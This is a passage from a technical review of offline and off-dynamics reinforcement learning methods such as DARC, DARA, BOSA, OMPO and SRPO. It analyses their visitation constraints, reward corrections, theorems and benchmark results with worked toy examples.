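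DOSER averages 93.2 on the nine locomotion datasets. A version that penalises all unfamiliar actions, wherever they lead, averages 91.6. Penalising only the detrimental ones raises this to 92.1, and the bonus for beneficial ones adds the remaining 1.1 points. Most of DOSER's performance on these tasks therefore comes from recognising unfamiliar actions. The exception for actions that lead to familiar states adds only 1.6 points on average, and its largest gain is 4.2 points, on HalfCheetah medium-replay.

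The detector misses many small deviations. When Wang and colleagues added noise to recorded actions, the detector flagged 58% of them at a standard deviation of 0.5 and 97% at a standard deviation of 1. Actions it misses never reach the check on the next state.

### Predicting where an unseen action leads

StaCQ and DOSER both rely on a dynamics model to predict the outcome of an action that was not recorded in that state. The model is trained on recorded transitions, so it has to extrapolate to make the predictions that the decision depends on. A state constraint therefore moves the extrapolation problem from the Q-function to the dynamics model.

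This can be a good trade because physical dynamics often vary smoothly, and similar motor commands have similar effects in similar poses. The model also learns from observed next states instead of its own estimates, so bootstrapping does not amplify its errors. But, as with Q-values, searching for the best prediction favours errors that make an action look good.

If the maze had a thin wall between cells 2 and 6, all the recorded runs would be the same. From other steps, a model might learn that moving right always shifts the agent one cell right. It would then predict that the agent can reach cell 6, and StaCQ's inverse model could be consistent with that prediction because it learned from the same data. The predicted return would still be 0.729, but the agent would push against the wall indefinitely and earn nothing, which is worse than the 0.162 available from recorded actions. The theorem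 that a state constraint never does worse does not apply here, because it assumes that the learner knows which states are reachable.

Randomness creates another problem. All three algorithms train their models with squared error, so the models predict an average. If an action throws a robot off the left or right side of a narrow bridge with equal probability, the average next position is the middle of the bridge, which may be a familiar state.

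Hepburn and colleagues' theory assumes deterministic dynamics and exact reachability, but their experiments use learned models. They acknowledge that model errors can affect StaCQ but do not vary the models' accuracy or the 10% threshold, so their results do not show how many false connections the algorithm can tolerate.

SCAS relies less on extrapolating far from the data, because it requires the policy to reach a known next state from a point very close to a recorded one, where a recorded action is likely to work. Mao and colleagues tested SCAS with models from earlier stages of training and found that returns rose as the model improved, then levelled off.

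DOSER's theory assumes that the model's error is below a fixed bound at every state-action pair, including those without data. It also assumes that errors in the model and the detector change the learned policy only in proportion to their size. Neither assumption follows from a good fit to the dataset.

Wang and colleagues trained DOSER's dynamics model for 10,000 or 20,000 steps instead of the usual 100,000. Performance fell on both HalfCheetah datasets they tried. On medium-replay, DOSER with a poorly trained model did worse than the version of DOSER that penalised every unfamiliar action without predicting its outcome.

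Wang and colleagues also trained five models and treated an unfamiliar action as detrimental when the models' predictions differed too much. This filtered out fewer than 5% of actions and brought no noticeable improvement. They think this suggests that the model generalises well to moderately unfamiliar actions, but note that five models may be too few to detect its uncertainty. Models with the same design and data can also make the same wrong prediction, as they would about the hidden wall.

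An undertrained model is inaccurate at recorded actions as well as unseen ones, so these experiments do not test a model that fits the data well and fails only at unseen actions. A more direct test would execute the unseen actions in the simulator and count how often the agent reaches the predicted state.

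## Transition visitation constraints

Transition constraints differ from state-action constraints only when the dynamics change, for example when the data come from a simulator (the source environment) and the policy will run on a real robot (the target environment).

### An action that stops working

In the two-state example, a policy that always chooses "stay" in $S$ has zero state-action divergence from source data in which staying always works. But it fails in a target environment where "stay" sometimes slips to the absorbing state $B$. With a slip probability of 0.02, the flow equation gives $d(S)=0.01/(1-0.99\times0.98)=0.336$ in the target, so the policy spends 66% of its discounted time in $B$.

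One measure of this change is the one-step log ratio of the source probability of staying to the target probability, $\log(1/0.98)\approx0.020$. Another is the KL divergence from source to target of the policy's whole transition visitation. The transition from $S$ back to $S$ has all the visitation in the source but only $0.336\times0.98=0.329$ in the target, so this divergence is $\log(1/0.329)\approx1.11$, 55 times the one-step figure. By the chain rule, the dynamics term contributes only 0.020, and the remaining 1.09 is a state term that builds up because the agent never returns from $B$.

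Suppose staying earns 1 per step in $S$, and the agent earns almost nothing in $B$. A second action, "brace", never slips in either environment but earns only 0.9. Always staying has a return of 100 in the source and 34 in the target, while always bracing has a return of 90 in both. A penalty based on the one-step ratio is too small to make the agent brace, but one based on the visitation ratio can be large enough.

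### Correcting the reward

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Chaudhari et al., 2020) uses the one-step ratio. Its algorithm, DARC, trains the agent mainly in the source environment, where experience is easier to collect, and collects a little experience in the target.

Let $T_\beta$ be the source dynamics and $T$ the target dynamics. The derivation starts from an ideal distribution over whole runs $\tau$ in the target, in which runs with higher rewards are exponentially more likely:

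$$p(\tau)\propto d_0(s_0)\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,e^{r(s_t,a_t)}.$$

The agent's runs in the source have the distribution

$$q(\tau)=d_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T_\beta(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

In $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ the starting distribution cancels. Minimising the divergence is then the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\Delta r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],\qquad \Delta r=-\log\frac{T_\beta(s'\mid s,a)}{T(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

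The term $-\log\pi$ is a standard bonus for varied actions. The new term, $\Delta r$, subtracts the log ratio of source to target dynamics from the reward. It is zero for a transition equally likely in both environments, and strongly negative for one that is common in the source but nearly impossible in the target, such as driving through a gap that a wall blocks in the target.

DARC estimates $\Delta r$ with a pair of classifiers instead of a dynamics model. One classifier sees $(s,a,s')$ and the other only $(s,a)$, and both predict whether a sample came from the target. A classifier's log-odds estimate a log density ratio, so

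$$\underbrace{\log\frac{c(s,a,s')}{1-c(s,a,s')}}_{\text{states, actions and dynamics}}-\underbrace{\log\frac{c(s,a)}{1-c(s,a)}}_{\text{states and actions}}=\log\frac{T(s'\mid s,a)}{T_\beta(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

The subtraction removes differences that arise only because the two datasets contain different states and actions. For example, suppose a state-action pair makes up 2% of the target data and 20% of the source data, and leads to $s'$ with probability 0.1 in the target and 0.5 in the source. The first classifier alone would give a correction of $\log(0.002/0.1)=-3.9$. Subtracting the second classifier's $\log(0.02/0.2)=-2.3$ leaves the correct value of $-1.6$. In the experiments, DARC did considerably worse without the second classifier.

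The classifiers also need to take the action as input. Eysenbach and colleagues built two grid environments that differ in one state, where the effects of "up" and "down" are swapped. They collected data with a uniformly random policy, so pairs of successive states had the same distribution in both environments. MATL, an earlier method whose classifier ignores actions, solved the task in none of its trials, while DARC solved it in 80%.

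### Where the correction falls short

The average of $\Delta r$ over the source's next states is $-\mathrm{KL}(T_\beta\|T)$, which is never positive. DARC therefore penalises any action whose effects differ between the environments, even if the action works better in the target.

The correction can also be too small. On the slippery floor, it lowers the reward for staying from 1 to 0.98, so the agent still prefers staying to bracing. Staying becomes the worse choice only if the correction has a weight of about 5 or more. The actual loss from slipping averages 0.66 per discounted step, but the correction depends only on the probability of a slip, not on how long its consequences last.

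DARC's own archery example shows another weakness. The agent practises outdoors in a crosswind for an indoor competition and chooses the angle of each shot. The best angle is about $-0.8$ degrees outdoors and 0 indoors. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the modified reward is highest near the indoor optimum when outcomes are combined through the logarithm of an average exponential. They report that a plain average, which DARC's training objective uses, gave no meaningful result. This is because the wind changes the distribution of landing points in the same way at every angle, so the average correction is about $-9.4$ for all of them and the best angle remains $-0.8$ degrees.

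The guarantee bounds DARC's loss relative to the best target policy by $4R_{\max}\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. $R_{\max}$ is the largest return of any run, including the bonus for varied actions, and $\epsilon$ limits the total KL between the two dynamics over a run. If returns lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the bound is informative only for $\epsilon$ below 0.125, which the slippery floor exceeds after seven steps. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the best target policy earns similar returns in both environments and concludes that this policy meets the KL limit. Similar returns do not imply similar dynamics, so the KL limit must be assumed separately.

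DARC nevertheless worked well in simulation. In each of three tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues disabled one joint of a robot (an arm, a HalfCheetah or a four-legged Ant) in the target environment only. In a fourth task, they placed a wall behind the HalfCheetah, again only in the target. On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or exceeded the final performance of training directly in the target, with 5 to 10 times less target experience. However, fine-tuning the source policy in the target did equally well on two tasks. Each experiment used only three random seeds.

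In another test, a humanoid robot received no task reward. Source runs always lasted 300 steps, whereas target runs ended when the robot fell. With DARC, the robot learned to stay upright for nearly the whole run, because continuing after a fall is possible only in the source. The correction suits cases where some source transitions are impossible in the target and the agent has other ways to complete the task.

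Physics simulators pose a further difficulty because they are nearly deterministic. If a robot becomes slightly heavier, the same action leads to a slightly different next state, and the exact log ratio is infinite for almost every transition. DARC avoids this by adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the classifiers' inputs. If the noise affected only the next state, the KL divergence between two outcomes 0.1 apart would be 0.005. The size of the penalty therefore depends heavily on the amount of noise, and performance fell when Eysenbach and colleagues used too little or too much.

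### The same correction with fixed datasets

Liu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *DARA*, apply the correction offline. DARA trains the two classifiers on a large source dataset and a small target dataset, then changes each source reward to

$$r-\eta\log\frac{T_\beta(s'\mid s,a)}{T(s'\mid s,a)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength and the log ratio is clipped to between $-10$ and 10. An ordinary offline algorithm then trains on both datasets. The correction handles the change in dynamics, and the offline algorithm handles unfamiliar actions. Together they limit the action and dynamics terms of the transition divergence, but usually not the state term.

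The main experiments used a tenth of a standard D4RL dataset as target data. The source data were about ten times as large and came from robots with a different body mass. The table compares normalised scores in the target environment.

| Dataset | Offline method | All target data | 10% of target data | 10% plus source, uncorrected | 10% plus source, DARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | BEAR | 52.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
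| Hopper, medium-replay | BCQ | 33.1 | 9.3 | 28.7 | 32.8 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | CQL | 48.6 | 9.6 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | CQL | 98.7 | 59.7 | 53.6 | 99.7 |
| Walker2d, medium | CQL | 79.2 | 42.9 | 80.0 | 81.7 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | CQL | 26.7 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | CQL | 111.0 | 49.5 | 63.5 | 93.3 |

The largest gain is on Hopper medium-expert, where uncorrected source data made CQL worse, but corrected data made it perform as well as training on the full target dataset. On Walker2d medium, the source data helped just as much without the correction. On both medium-replay datasets, CQL did worse with DARA than with the small target dataset alone. BCQ almost fully recovered on Hopper medium-replay, so the failure there depends on both the offline algorithm and the change in dynamics.

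Across the eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets with altered body mass, CQL averaged 55.0 with all the target data and 27.7 with a tenth of it. Adding source data to that tenth raised the average to 32.2 without the correction and 44.2 with it. Even with the correction, adding source data may still lower the score on a particular task.

DARA also works when the target data contain no rewards, because the classifiers need only states and actions. Liu and colleagues used it to transfer BCQ policies from a simulator to a real four-legged robot facing stairs. The average distance rose from 0.85 to 1.35 with medium data, and by a little over 20% with each of two other datasets. They also estimated the ratio from two learned dynamics models instead of classifiers. Overall performance was similar, but individual scores differed widely. For example, CQL on Hopper medium scored 45.9 with the models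 and 59.3 with the classifiers.

### Filtering or rewriting source transitions

A learner can also leave out of training any source transitions that are implausible in the target. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Beyond OOD State Actions* with an algorithm called BOSA. They start from the result that if the environment is deterministic and the data contain every state-action pair the policy uses, the recorded transitions introduce no error into the policy's value estimates. They show that this result about support constraints fails for mixed source and target data, because a recorded pair may come with a next state that only the source would produce.

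The slippery floor illustrates the problem, even though its transitions are random. Suppose the learner pools ten source samples of "stay" with every target sample. The slip probability in the pooled data is $0.02/11\approx0.0018$, which implies that the agent spends 15% of its discounted time in $B$ instead of the true 66%. A state-action support constraint doesn't help, because the data contain "stay" many times.

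BOSA has two support constraints. One keeps the policy's actions within the support of the combined data, and the other keeps transitions that conflict with the target dynamics out of value training. For the second constraint, BOSA models only the target transitions, whereas DARA has to characterise the difference between the source and target environments. BOSA also lowers value estimates on source data so that the policy cannot exploit overestimated values.

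Trained on source data plus 10% of the target data, BOSA reached 74.4% of the best performance offline methods achieved with all the target data. Most of the other offline methods tested gained little from adding the source data.

A filter removes source transitions that falsely suggest an opportunity in the target, but it does not add hazards missing from the source data. On the slippery floor, the agent returns to $S$ with probability 0.98 in the target, so every source sample passes the filter and the pooled slip probability is still 0.0018.

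Rewriting the source transitions could solve this. The learner would fit a dynamics model to the target data, keep each source state and action, and replace the recorded next state with a sample from the model. If the model had learned the slip probability correctly, the rewritten data would imply the correct 66%. But this method relies on the model for every source state and action, including those in regions with no target data. The model must also sample from the possible outcomes instead of predicting their average.

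### Matching whole visitation distributions

OMPO (Luo et al.) compares visitation distributions instead of single steps. It is an online method for agents that store experience from earlier policies, a simulator or an environment that has since changed.

Let $\rho_\pi$ be the policy's transition visitation in the target, $\hat\rho_\pi$ its visitation under the dynamics that produced the stored data, and $\rho_\beta$ the visitation in the stored data. If rewards are positive, reweighting the average and applying Jensen's inequality gives

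$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho_\pi}[\log r]-\mathrm{KL}(\hat\rho_\pi\|\rho_\pi).$$

The left side rises with the target return. The right side is the average log reward under the old dynamics, minus the gap between the policy's visitation under those dynamics and in the target. For a policy that always stays on the slippery floor, the right side is $0-1.11=-1.11$, close to the left side's true value of about $-1.09$. For a policy that always braces, both sides are $\log0.9=-0.105$. Maximising this bound therefore selects bracing, whereas DARC's correction did not.

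The KL term then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\rho_\pi\|\rho_\pi)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho_\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\rho_\beta}{\rho_\pi}\Big]}_{\text{change in policy and dynamics}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\hat\rho_\pi\|\rho_\beta)}_{\text{change in policy}}.$$

The first part compares stored data with what the current policy does in the target, so it reflects changes in both the policy and the dynamics. The second compares two policies under the same old dynamics. OMPO gives both parts a weight $\alpha$ and replaces the second with an f-divergence:

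$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho_\pi}\Big[\log r-\alpha\log\frac{\rho_\beta}{\rho_\pi}\Big]-\alpha D_f(\hat\rho_\pi\|\rho_\beta).$$

The ratio appears inverted in Luo and colleagues' proposition, but their formula for computing it from a classifier has the sign used here. With this sign, if the environment is unchanged and the divergence is KL, the two penalties cancel exactly, so the objective corrects for the use of old data without pulling the policy towards it.

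To estimate the first part, OMPO keeps a local buffer of the 1,000 newest transitions, which the current policy collected in the target. A global buffer holds up to a million older ones. A single classifier on $(s,a,s')$ separates the two buffers, and its log-odds give $R=\log(\rho_\beta/\rho_\pi)$. There is no second classifier because OMPO needs the whole visitation ratio, including the differences in states and actions. The same kind of change of variables as in AlgaeDICE then removes the unknown $\hat\rho_\pi$:

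$$\max_\pi\min_Q\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[Q(s_0,a_0)]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\beta}\Big[f^*\Big(\frac{\log r-\alpha R+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big)\Big].$$

The practical version departs from the theory in several ways. It passes a single recorded next state through the convex function $f^*$, which causes the same upward bias as in OptiDICE if transitions are random. The derivation requires $D_f$ to be at least as large as KL, but the experiments use a cubic $f$, for which $D_f$ is smaller than KL when the distributions are close. The experiments also set $\alpha=0.001$, which reduces the penalty for staying on the slippery floor from 1.11 to 0.001. Staying then scores higher than bracing again, as it would for any $\alpha$ below about 0.095.

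In the domain adaptation experiments, Luo and colleagues doubled the torso and foot sizes of Hopper and Walker2d in the target environment. For Ant and Humanoid, they doubled gravity and added a headwind. OMPO outperformed DARC and SAC, a standard algorithm, which was trained on data from both the source and target environments. On Walker2d, OMPO nearly converged within 60,000 steps in the target environment.

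Removing OMPO's classifier shows how much the transition ratio contributes. On Hopper with unchanged dynamics, OMPO without the classifier performed about as well as SAC. When the dynamics differed, its results varied widely between runs and it got stuck at poor policies. A smaller local buffer made the classifier unstable, while a larger one contained outdated behaviour.

On robot manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, OMPO succeeded 84% of the time at hammering and 93% at opening a drawer, compared with 15% and 64% for the better of two standard algorithms. These tasks used their original dynamics, so the gains come from better use of old data and don't show that OMPO is robust to changed dynamics.

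### Matching transitions to fit a model

TOM, from Ma and colleagues, keeps the policy fixed and adjusts a learned dynamics model $\hat T$ until the policy has nearly the same transition visitation in the model as in the real environment. The aim is to use the model's limited capacity on transitions that matter to the current policy. For example, if a car has learned to stay on the road, the model does not need to be accurate about the rocks beside it.

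The mathematics is the same as in imitation learning, except that the policy and dynamics swap roles. The pair $(s,a)$ is treated as the state, and $s'$ as the action. TOM solves for a weight on each stored transition, then trains the model by ordinary maximum likelihood on the weighted data. It performed best on four of five simulated robots, and on Humanoid its policy earned at least 60% more reward than one trained with an unweighted model. All the stored data came from one unchanged environment, so TOM does not correct a difference between source and target dynamics.

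### What the source and target data must contain

DARC assumes that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the source:

$$T(s'\mid s,a)>0\ \Rightarrow\ T_\beta(s'\mid s,a)>0.$$

Otherwise the best target behaviour might depend on something the agent can't practise, such as crossing a bridge that exists only in the target. The slippery floor violates this condition too, because the source never slips. DARC can register the slip only as a slightly lower probability of staying, because its source data contains no transitions into $B$.

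The reverse is not required: source transitions can be impossible in the target, because they receive a large penalty and the agent learns to avoid them. This may explain why DARC succeeded with the wall behind the HalfCheetah, even though bouncing off the wall was possible only in the target. The agent needed to learn that running backwards would fail, but not what a collision would do.

The learner needs some target data, because it cannot detect a change in dynamics from source data alone. It needs more when the difference is rarer. With ten target samples of "stay", there is an 82% chance of seeing no slips, and the learner would need 149 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Estimating the slip probability accurately would take many more. The samples must also cover the states and actions where the environments differ, or the classifiers will have to extrapolate there.

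The methods obtain these samples differently. DARC usually collected one target step for every ten source steps. OMPO has to keep refilling its 1,000-step buffer with samples from the current policy. DARA and BOSA can use a fixed target dataset, which suits settings where experimenting in the target is dangerous. However, they cannot collect more data if the policy moves somewhere the dataset does not cover.

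### Perturbations after training

A target sample describes the environment at the time of collection, and the dynamics may change again once the policy is in use. Let $T$ now be the dynamics during training and $\tilde T$ those during use, and let $\tilde\mu_\pi$ be the policy's state-action visitation under $\tilde T$. An identity that Liu and colleagues prove for DARA gives the exact change in return:

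$$J_{\tilde T}(\pi)-J_T(\pi)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\tilde\mu_\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\tilde T}[V^\pi(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[V^\pi(s')]\Big].$$

Here $V^\pi$ is the value under the training dynamics. On the slippery floor, $V^\pi$ is 100 in $S$ and about 0 in $B$, so the change is $99\times0.336\times0.02\times(-100)\approx-66$, as found earlier. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on how often the policy encounters it, how much it changes the next state, and how much less valuable the new next state is.

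A transition constraint does not directly control that loss of value. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of drives down the middle of a road and along a cliff edge. A policy that imitates either half is equally far from the data, but a gust of wind that is harmless on the road is fatal at the cliff edge. The constraint keeps the policy where the learner can predict outcomes under the recorded dynamics, but it doesn't guarantee a margin for error if those dynamics change.

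Robust reinforcement learning addresses this by planning for the worst dynamics within some neighbourhood of the estimated ones. As with visitation, a limit on $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde T\|T)$ rules out anything absent from the data, which here includes any slip. A total variation limit of 0.02 allows the slip.

However, the same total variation limit allows "brace" to slip. The worst-case returns are 34 for staying and 30 for bracing, so a robust planner would stay, even though bracing earns 90 in the actual target. To choose correctly, the planner needs information about which actions a perturbation is likely to affect.

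Luo and colleagues tested OMPO in environments whose dynamics kept changing during training. Hopper and Walker2d changed size from one run to the next, while gravity and wind varied at every step for Ant and Humanoid. OMPO outperformed two methods designed for changing dynamics, and coped with variations of up to three times normal gravity. It coped by continuing to learn from its local buffer, so the result shows fast adaptation but not that a fixed policy would withstand a sudden change. When the agent saw only images, which do not show wind or gravity, OMPO could barely learn.

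Domain randomisation prepares a policy for deployment by varying the source dynamics during training. It greatly improved OMPO's results in the domain adaptation experiments, but for three of the four robots, the randomised ranges included the target values. For example, gravity for Ant and Humanoid varied from 16.6 to 22.6, and the target was 19.6. The designers had to know roughly what the target would be like, and the experiments did not test those three robots on perturbations outside the training range.

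## State visitation constraints when the dynamics change

When the dynamics change, Luo et al. and Liu et al. add the next state to the comparison. A state constraint instead ignores actions and compares only states, on the assumption that good policies pass through similar states in both environments even if they need different actions to do so.

Suppose "push" keeps an agent in a safe state $S$ in the source environment, and "pull" sends it to an absorbing state $B$. In the target environment, the effects are swapped. The data come from an agent that always pushed. In the target, a policy that copies this agent moves to $B$ on the first step and, at $\gamma=0.99$, spends 99% of its discounted time there. A policy that always pulls stays in $S$, so its state divergence from the data is zero. A KL limit on transitions rules out both policies, and every other policy, because the data contain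 neither a push that leads to $B$ nor a pull that leads to $S$.

In *State Regularized Policy Optimization on Data with Dynamics Shift*, Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a simulated pendulum. They trained one policy with gravity set to 5 and another with gravity set to 10. Both policies spent most of their time at low speeds and small angles, but their most common torques differed. Changing the friction instead of the gravity had the same effect.

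### Imitating states without actions

State matching across environments comes from imitation learning, where the expert may have a different body from the learner. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, developed an offline version called SMODICE. The learner has recordings of the expert's states, with distribution $d_E$, and a dataset of transitions from its own environment, with visitations $d_O$ and $\mu_O$. The aim is to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_E)$, but an offline learner has no samples from $d_\pi$. Ma and colleagues therefore use the bound

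$$\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_E)=\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\Big[\log\frac{d_O(s)}{d_E(s)}\Big]+\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|d_O)\le\mathbb{E}_{d_\pi}\Big[\log\frac{d_O(s)}{d_E(s)}\Big]+\mathrm{KL}(\mu_\pi\|\mu_O).$$

Zhu, Dai and colleagues used this bound for pairs of successive states, and here it is applied to single states. It compares the learner with the expert only through the states they visit, so the expert's dynamics may differ from the learner's.

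Minimising the bound amounts to offline learning with the reward $R(s)=\log(d_E(s)/d_O(s))$ and a state-action penalty. A classifier on states estimates this reward. If a state makes up 10% of the expert's visits and 1% of the dataset, its reward is 2.3; if the proportions are reversed, it is $-2.3$. SMODICE then solves the same kind of problem as OptiDICE does and extracts a policy by weighted imitation. In theory, the dataset must contain every state the expert visits but need not contain the expert's actions.

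In one grid experiment, the expert could move diagonally, but the learner could move only horizontally or vertically. The learner could not match a diagonal path exactly because it had to cross cells that the expert skipped. SMODICE used a random agent's data to find the policy whose state distribution was closest to the expert's. In another grid experiment, SMODICE was given a single goal state instead of recordings of an expert, which Ma and colleagues treat as imitating an expert that teleports to the goal.

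### Matching good states while maximising reward

Pure imitation needs an expert and does not aim to outperform it. SRPO, the method of Xue and colleagues, keeps the reward and adds a state constraint:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathrm{KL}(d_\pi\|\zeta)\le\epsilon,$$

where $\zeta$ is the state distribution of optimal policies in other environments. With a multiplier $\lambda$, the constraint becomes an extra reward of $\lambda\log(\zeta(s)/d_\pi(s))$.

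SRPO is added to methods that use a context encoder, a network that infers the current dynamics from recent experience and gives the result to the policy. Xue and colleagues argue that such methods use data inefficiently, because the policy for one environment learns little from data collected in the others. In their experiments, CaDM, an online method of this kind, did worse with five gravity settings than with three, even though it had the same amount of data per setting. With SRPO added, it benefited from the extra data.

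The theory assumes that if some action can take the agent from $s$ to $s'$ in one environment, some action can also do so in the other. Xue and colleagues call such environments homomorphous. Pendulums of different lengths are an example, since a longer one can follow the same path with more force.

Let $m$ be the largest difference between the next states that the two environments produce for the same state and action. Let $c_r$ be the largest change in reward per unit change in action when both the current and next states stay fixed. Finally, let $c_T$ be the largest change in action per unit change in next state. If the policy's state distribution is within a KL divergence of $\epsilon$ of the optimal one from the other environment, the theorem states that

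$$J(\pi)\ge J(\pi^*)-\frac{c_rc_Tm+2c_r+\sqrt2\,R_{\max}\sqrt\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The term $c_rc_Tm$ arises because some action in the new environment leads to the same next state as the old environment's best action. That action differs from the old one by at most $c_Tm$, so it lowers the reward by at most $c_rc_Tm$. Since the agent still reaches the same next state, these losses add up over time but do not make its later states diverge from the old ones.

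For Hopper, Xue and colleagues report $c_r=0.001$ and $R_{\max}=3.8$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the allowed loss is about 54 out of a largest possible return of 380. For Ant, whose reward depends more on the action, $c_r=0.5$ and $R_{\max}=6$. The term $2c_r$ alone allows a loss of 100 out of 600, even if the state distributions match perfectly.

The theorem has two limitations that its constants don't reflect. One is that it treats transitions as deterministic. Suppose an agent on the slippery floor can only stay in $S$ or leave on purpose. Both moves are possible in both environments, but the best policy spends 100% of its time in $S$ in the source environment and 34% in the target environment.

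The bound can also fail if the reward depends on the next state. Suppose only clockwise moves earn a reward on the ring from the earlier example. The counterclockwise agent has the optimal state distribution and $c_r$ is zero, so the theorem would guarantee an optimal return, but the agent earns nothing. This failure matters less for simulated robots, because their states include speed, which determines most of the reward.

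Another theorem shows that the optimal state distributions are identical if the best action in every state is better than every other action by more than $(2-\gamma)c_rc_Tm/(1-\gamma)$. This condition usually fails with continuous actions, because actions close enough to the best one are almost as good. The theorem therefore does not explain SRPO's results on robots.

### How SRPO works in practice

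The optimal state distribution $\zeta$ is unknown, so SRPO uses estimated values to guess which states are typical of good policies. In each batch, it labels the 20% of states with the highest values as good, or 50% for medium-expert data. A classifier $D(s)$ learns to separate these states from the rest, and SRPO adds a bonus based on $D/(1-D)$ to the reward. In the derivation, the bonus uses the logarithm of this ratio, but the published pseudocode adds the ratio itself. For $D=0.9$, the logarithm is about 2.2 and the ratio is 9.

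The classifier in SRPO's practical version compares valuable states with less valuable ones, rather than a reference distribution with the current policy's visits. A true density-ratio penalty would discourage the policy from visiting a good state too often, but SRPO's bonus is unlikely to shrink as visits to that state increase. The method is therefore closer to a reward for reaching promising states than to a strict visitation constraint.

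In offline tests, Xue and colleagues added SRPO to MAPLE, a method with a context encoder and a learned dynamics model. They combined data from simulators with different physical settings. The table gives each robot's average score over four datasets, on D4RL's usual scale.

| Robot | MAPLE | MAPLE with DARA | MAPLE with SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 43.8 | 50.5 | 47.3 |
| Hopper | 69.5 | 62.8 | 83.8 |
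| HalfCheetah | 46.5 | 47.8 | 51.3 |
| Average | 53.3 | 53.7 | 60.8 |

SRPO's advantage over DARA comes entirely from Hopper. Xue and colleagues suggest that Hopper benefits most because it has fewer ways to move well. Walker2d can keep its balance with many different movements, so good policies may visit different states.

The table's SRPO scores also depend on tuning, since the score for each dataset is the better of the results from two bonus strengths, $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.3$. With the same strength for all datasets, the averages were 54 and 53, no better than MAPLE alone or with DARA.

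Constraining states and actions together instead of states alone lowered the average from 61 to 54. This supports leaving actions out of the constraint, but again most of the difference came from Hopper, and on each of the other robots it was at most 2 points. SRPO's gain was larger with a third of the data, when the average over six datasets was 58 with SRPO, 44 with DARA and 39 with MAPLE alone.

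The return depends heavily on the quality of the reference states. Xue and colleagues trained policies for Hopper in a medium ten times as dense as the original, using reference states from policies in the original environment. The return was 3,748 with states from an expert policy, 913 with states from a partly trained policy and 44 with states from a random policy.

### States that some environments rule out

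A change in dynamics can make a good state unreachable or useless. In *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, Xue, Feng and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a grid that contains two blocks of lava. One is always in row 1, and the other can be in any row from 2 to 5. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.02 for each step, and the run ends if it enters lava. The state is the agent's row and column and whether lava is one step away.

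The best route passes through a lava-free state in row 3 when the movable block is in row 2, but cannot visit that state when the block is in row 4. A policy trained to match good states from both versions therefore has misleading targets. Similarly, a self-driving car can cross a junction safely at high speed in light traffic, but not in heavy traffic.

The remedy, ASOR, matches only globally accessible states. A state $s$ is globally accessible if, in every environment under consideration, some policy visits it with positive probability. ASOR takes an optimal policy's state distribution in one environment, removes everything outside the set $S^+$ of globally accessible states, and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then maximises average return while keeping the learned policy's state distribution close to this reference in every environment.

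Removing inaccessible states still leaves states that are accessible in every environment but worth visiting only in some. For example, a side road may always be open but only be a good route when the main road is closed.

The theory also relaxes SRPO's assumption about one-step moves. A move that takes one step in one environment may take up to $M$ steps in another, if the detour changes the return by at most about $R_s$. SRPO's assumption is the special case $M=1$, $R_s=0$. In the lava grid, $M=3$ and $R_s=0.03$.

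Let $\bar J(\pi)$ be a policy's average return over the environments, and $\pi^*_\theta$ the best policy for environment $\theta$. The guarantee is

$$\bar J(\pi)\ge\max_\theta\bar J(\pi^*_\theta)-\frac{2R_s+6c_r+2R_{\max}\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon$ limits the distance between the policy's state distribution and the reference in every environment.

This bound on the loss grows in proportion to the effective horizon, whereas earlier bounds grow with its square. At $\gamma=0.99$, the factor is 100 instead of 10,000. The improvement comes from assuming more about the policy. As in the trust-region argument, limiting the state distribution directly avoids the extra factor that comes from converting single-step differences into a state gap. Training must therefore achieve a small $\epsilon$ in every environment, which is impossible if the agent must spend much time outside $S^+$.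 Like SRPO's theorem, the bound also requires a reward that depends little on the next state.

Xue and colleagues define $\epsilon$ as a limit on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded variant of the KL divergence. But as two distributions get closer, their total variation distance can shrink as slowly as the square root of this divergence, and the difference in return can shrink just as slowly. So the bound is reliable only if $\epsilon$ limits total variation.

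Even then, the bound is loose in the lava grid, where $c_r=0$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the term $2R_s$ alone allows a loss of 6, although the best possible return is about 1. If the best route in one version crossed a cell with a reward of $-100$ that the best routes in other versions avoid, $R_s$ would rise to about 100. A second theorem covers learning from $m$ sampled states and adds an error proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, again multiplied by the effective horizon.

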